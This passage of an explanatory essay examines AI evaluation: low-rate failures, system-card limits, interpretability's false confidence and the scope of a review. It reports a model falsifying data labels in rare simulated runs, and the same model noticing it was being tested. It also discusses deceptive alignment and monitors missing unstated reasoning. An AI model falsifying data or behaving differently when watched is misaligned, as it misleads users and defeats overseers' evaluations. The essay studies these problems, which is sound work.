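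Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a much rarer failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of missing this. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Apollo had three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

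On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Partial understanding and false confidence

Barez and colleagues argue that red-teaming and other behavioural measures do not reliably detect failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and tests while pursuing other aims. They say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with these failures. They treat interpretability as one of many methods, to be used alongside behavioural tests.

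Their survey lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The other risks are that methods fail in deployment, that people maliciously use what researchers learn about a model, and that the work takes money and time from other safety work. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

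False confidence does the most damage when it leads a developer to test less. Suppose a developer finds a circuit behind some wrong doses, sees no sign of it in a new model, and cuts the random sample of answers from 3,000 to 300. Even if all 300 are correct, the upper bound on the rate of wrong doses from all causes is about ten times higher than it would be with 3,000 correct answers. Keeping the full sample and using the circuit to choose extra questions would be safer.

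The Opus 4.7 experiment combined the two kinds of evidence well. Anthropic changed the model's internals and measured the effect by sampling its behaviour. The result didn't depend on a label being right, and the change revealed something that the unaltered model's behaviour did not.

Behavioural tests can produce false confidence too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. It raises the concerns that the monitors miss reasoning that never appears in the chain of thought, and that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview raised problems, including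 time pressure and open questions about evaluation awareness, but it could share blind spots with Opus 4.7.

### What a published review can show

System cards are mostly self-reported. The developer chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Interpretability results are especially hard for outsiders to check because they need the model's weights to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish unflattering results, and the AISI and Apollo findings appear in OpenAI's own card. Developers also correct mistakes, as OpenAI did on 22 September when it revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had configured the tests wrongly.

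A successful example of interpretability in a card shows that a method worked at least once. It doesn't show how many other attempts found nothing, or how often the method misses a problem. Researchers can count the misses only when they have planted the faults, as in AuditBench.

Failures after a review are some of the best evidence of what it missed. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic cites increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The behavior of earlier models caused that uncertainty, which affected how Anthropic assessed later ones.

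To tell whether a later failure reveals a gap in a review, people need to know what the review covered. CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, but this shows a flaw in DeepSeek's review only if the review claimed to cover such prompts. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 has a clear scope. It covers autonomous actions by the model that could contribute to a catastrophe and excludes threats in which deliberate human misuse is central. If the model told a user the wrong dose of ibuprofen, that would not contradict the report's conclusion that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

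A developer could publish an equally specific scope for dosing errors, such as "3,000 questions in English about 200 medicines, one at a time, for children of 5 to 40 kg". If the model later recommended a wrong dose for a child taking two medicines, anyone could see that the review had not tested such cases. If it recommended a wrong dose of a single listed medicine for a 20 kg child, the error would be within scope, and the developer would have to find out whether the review missed it because of the questions, the grading or chance.
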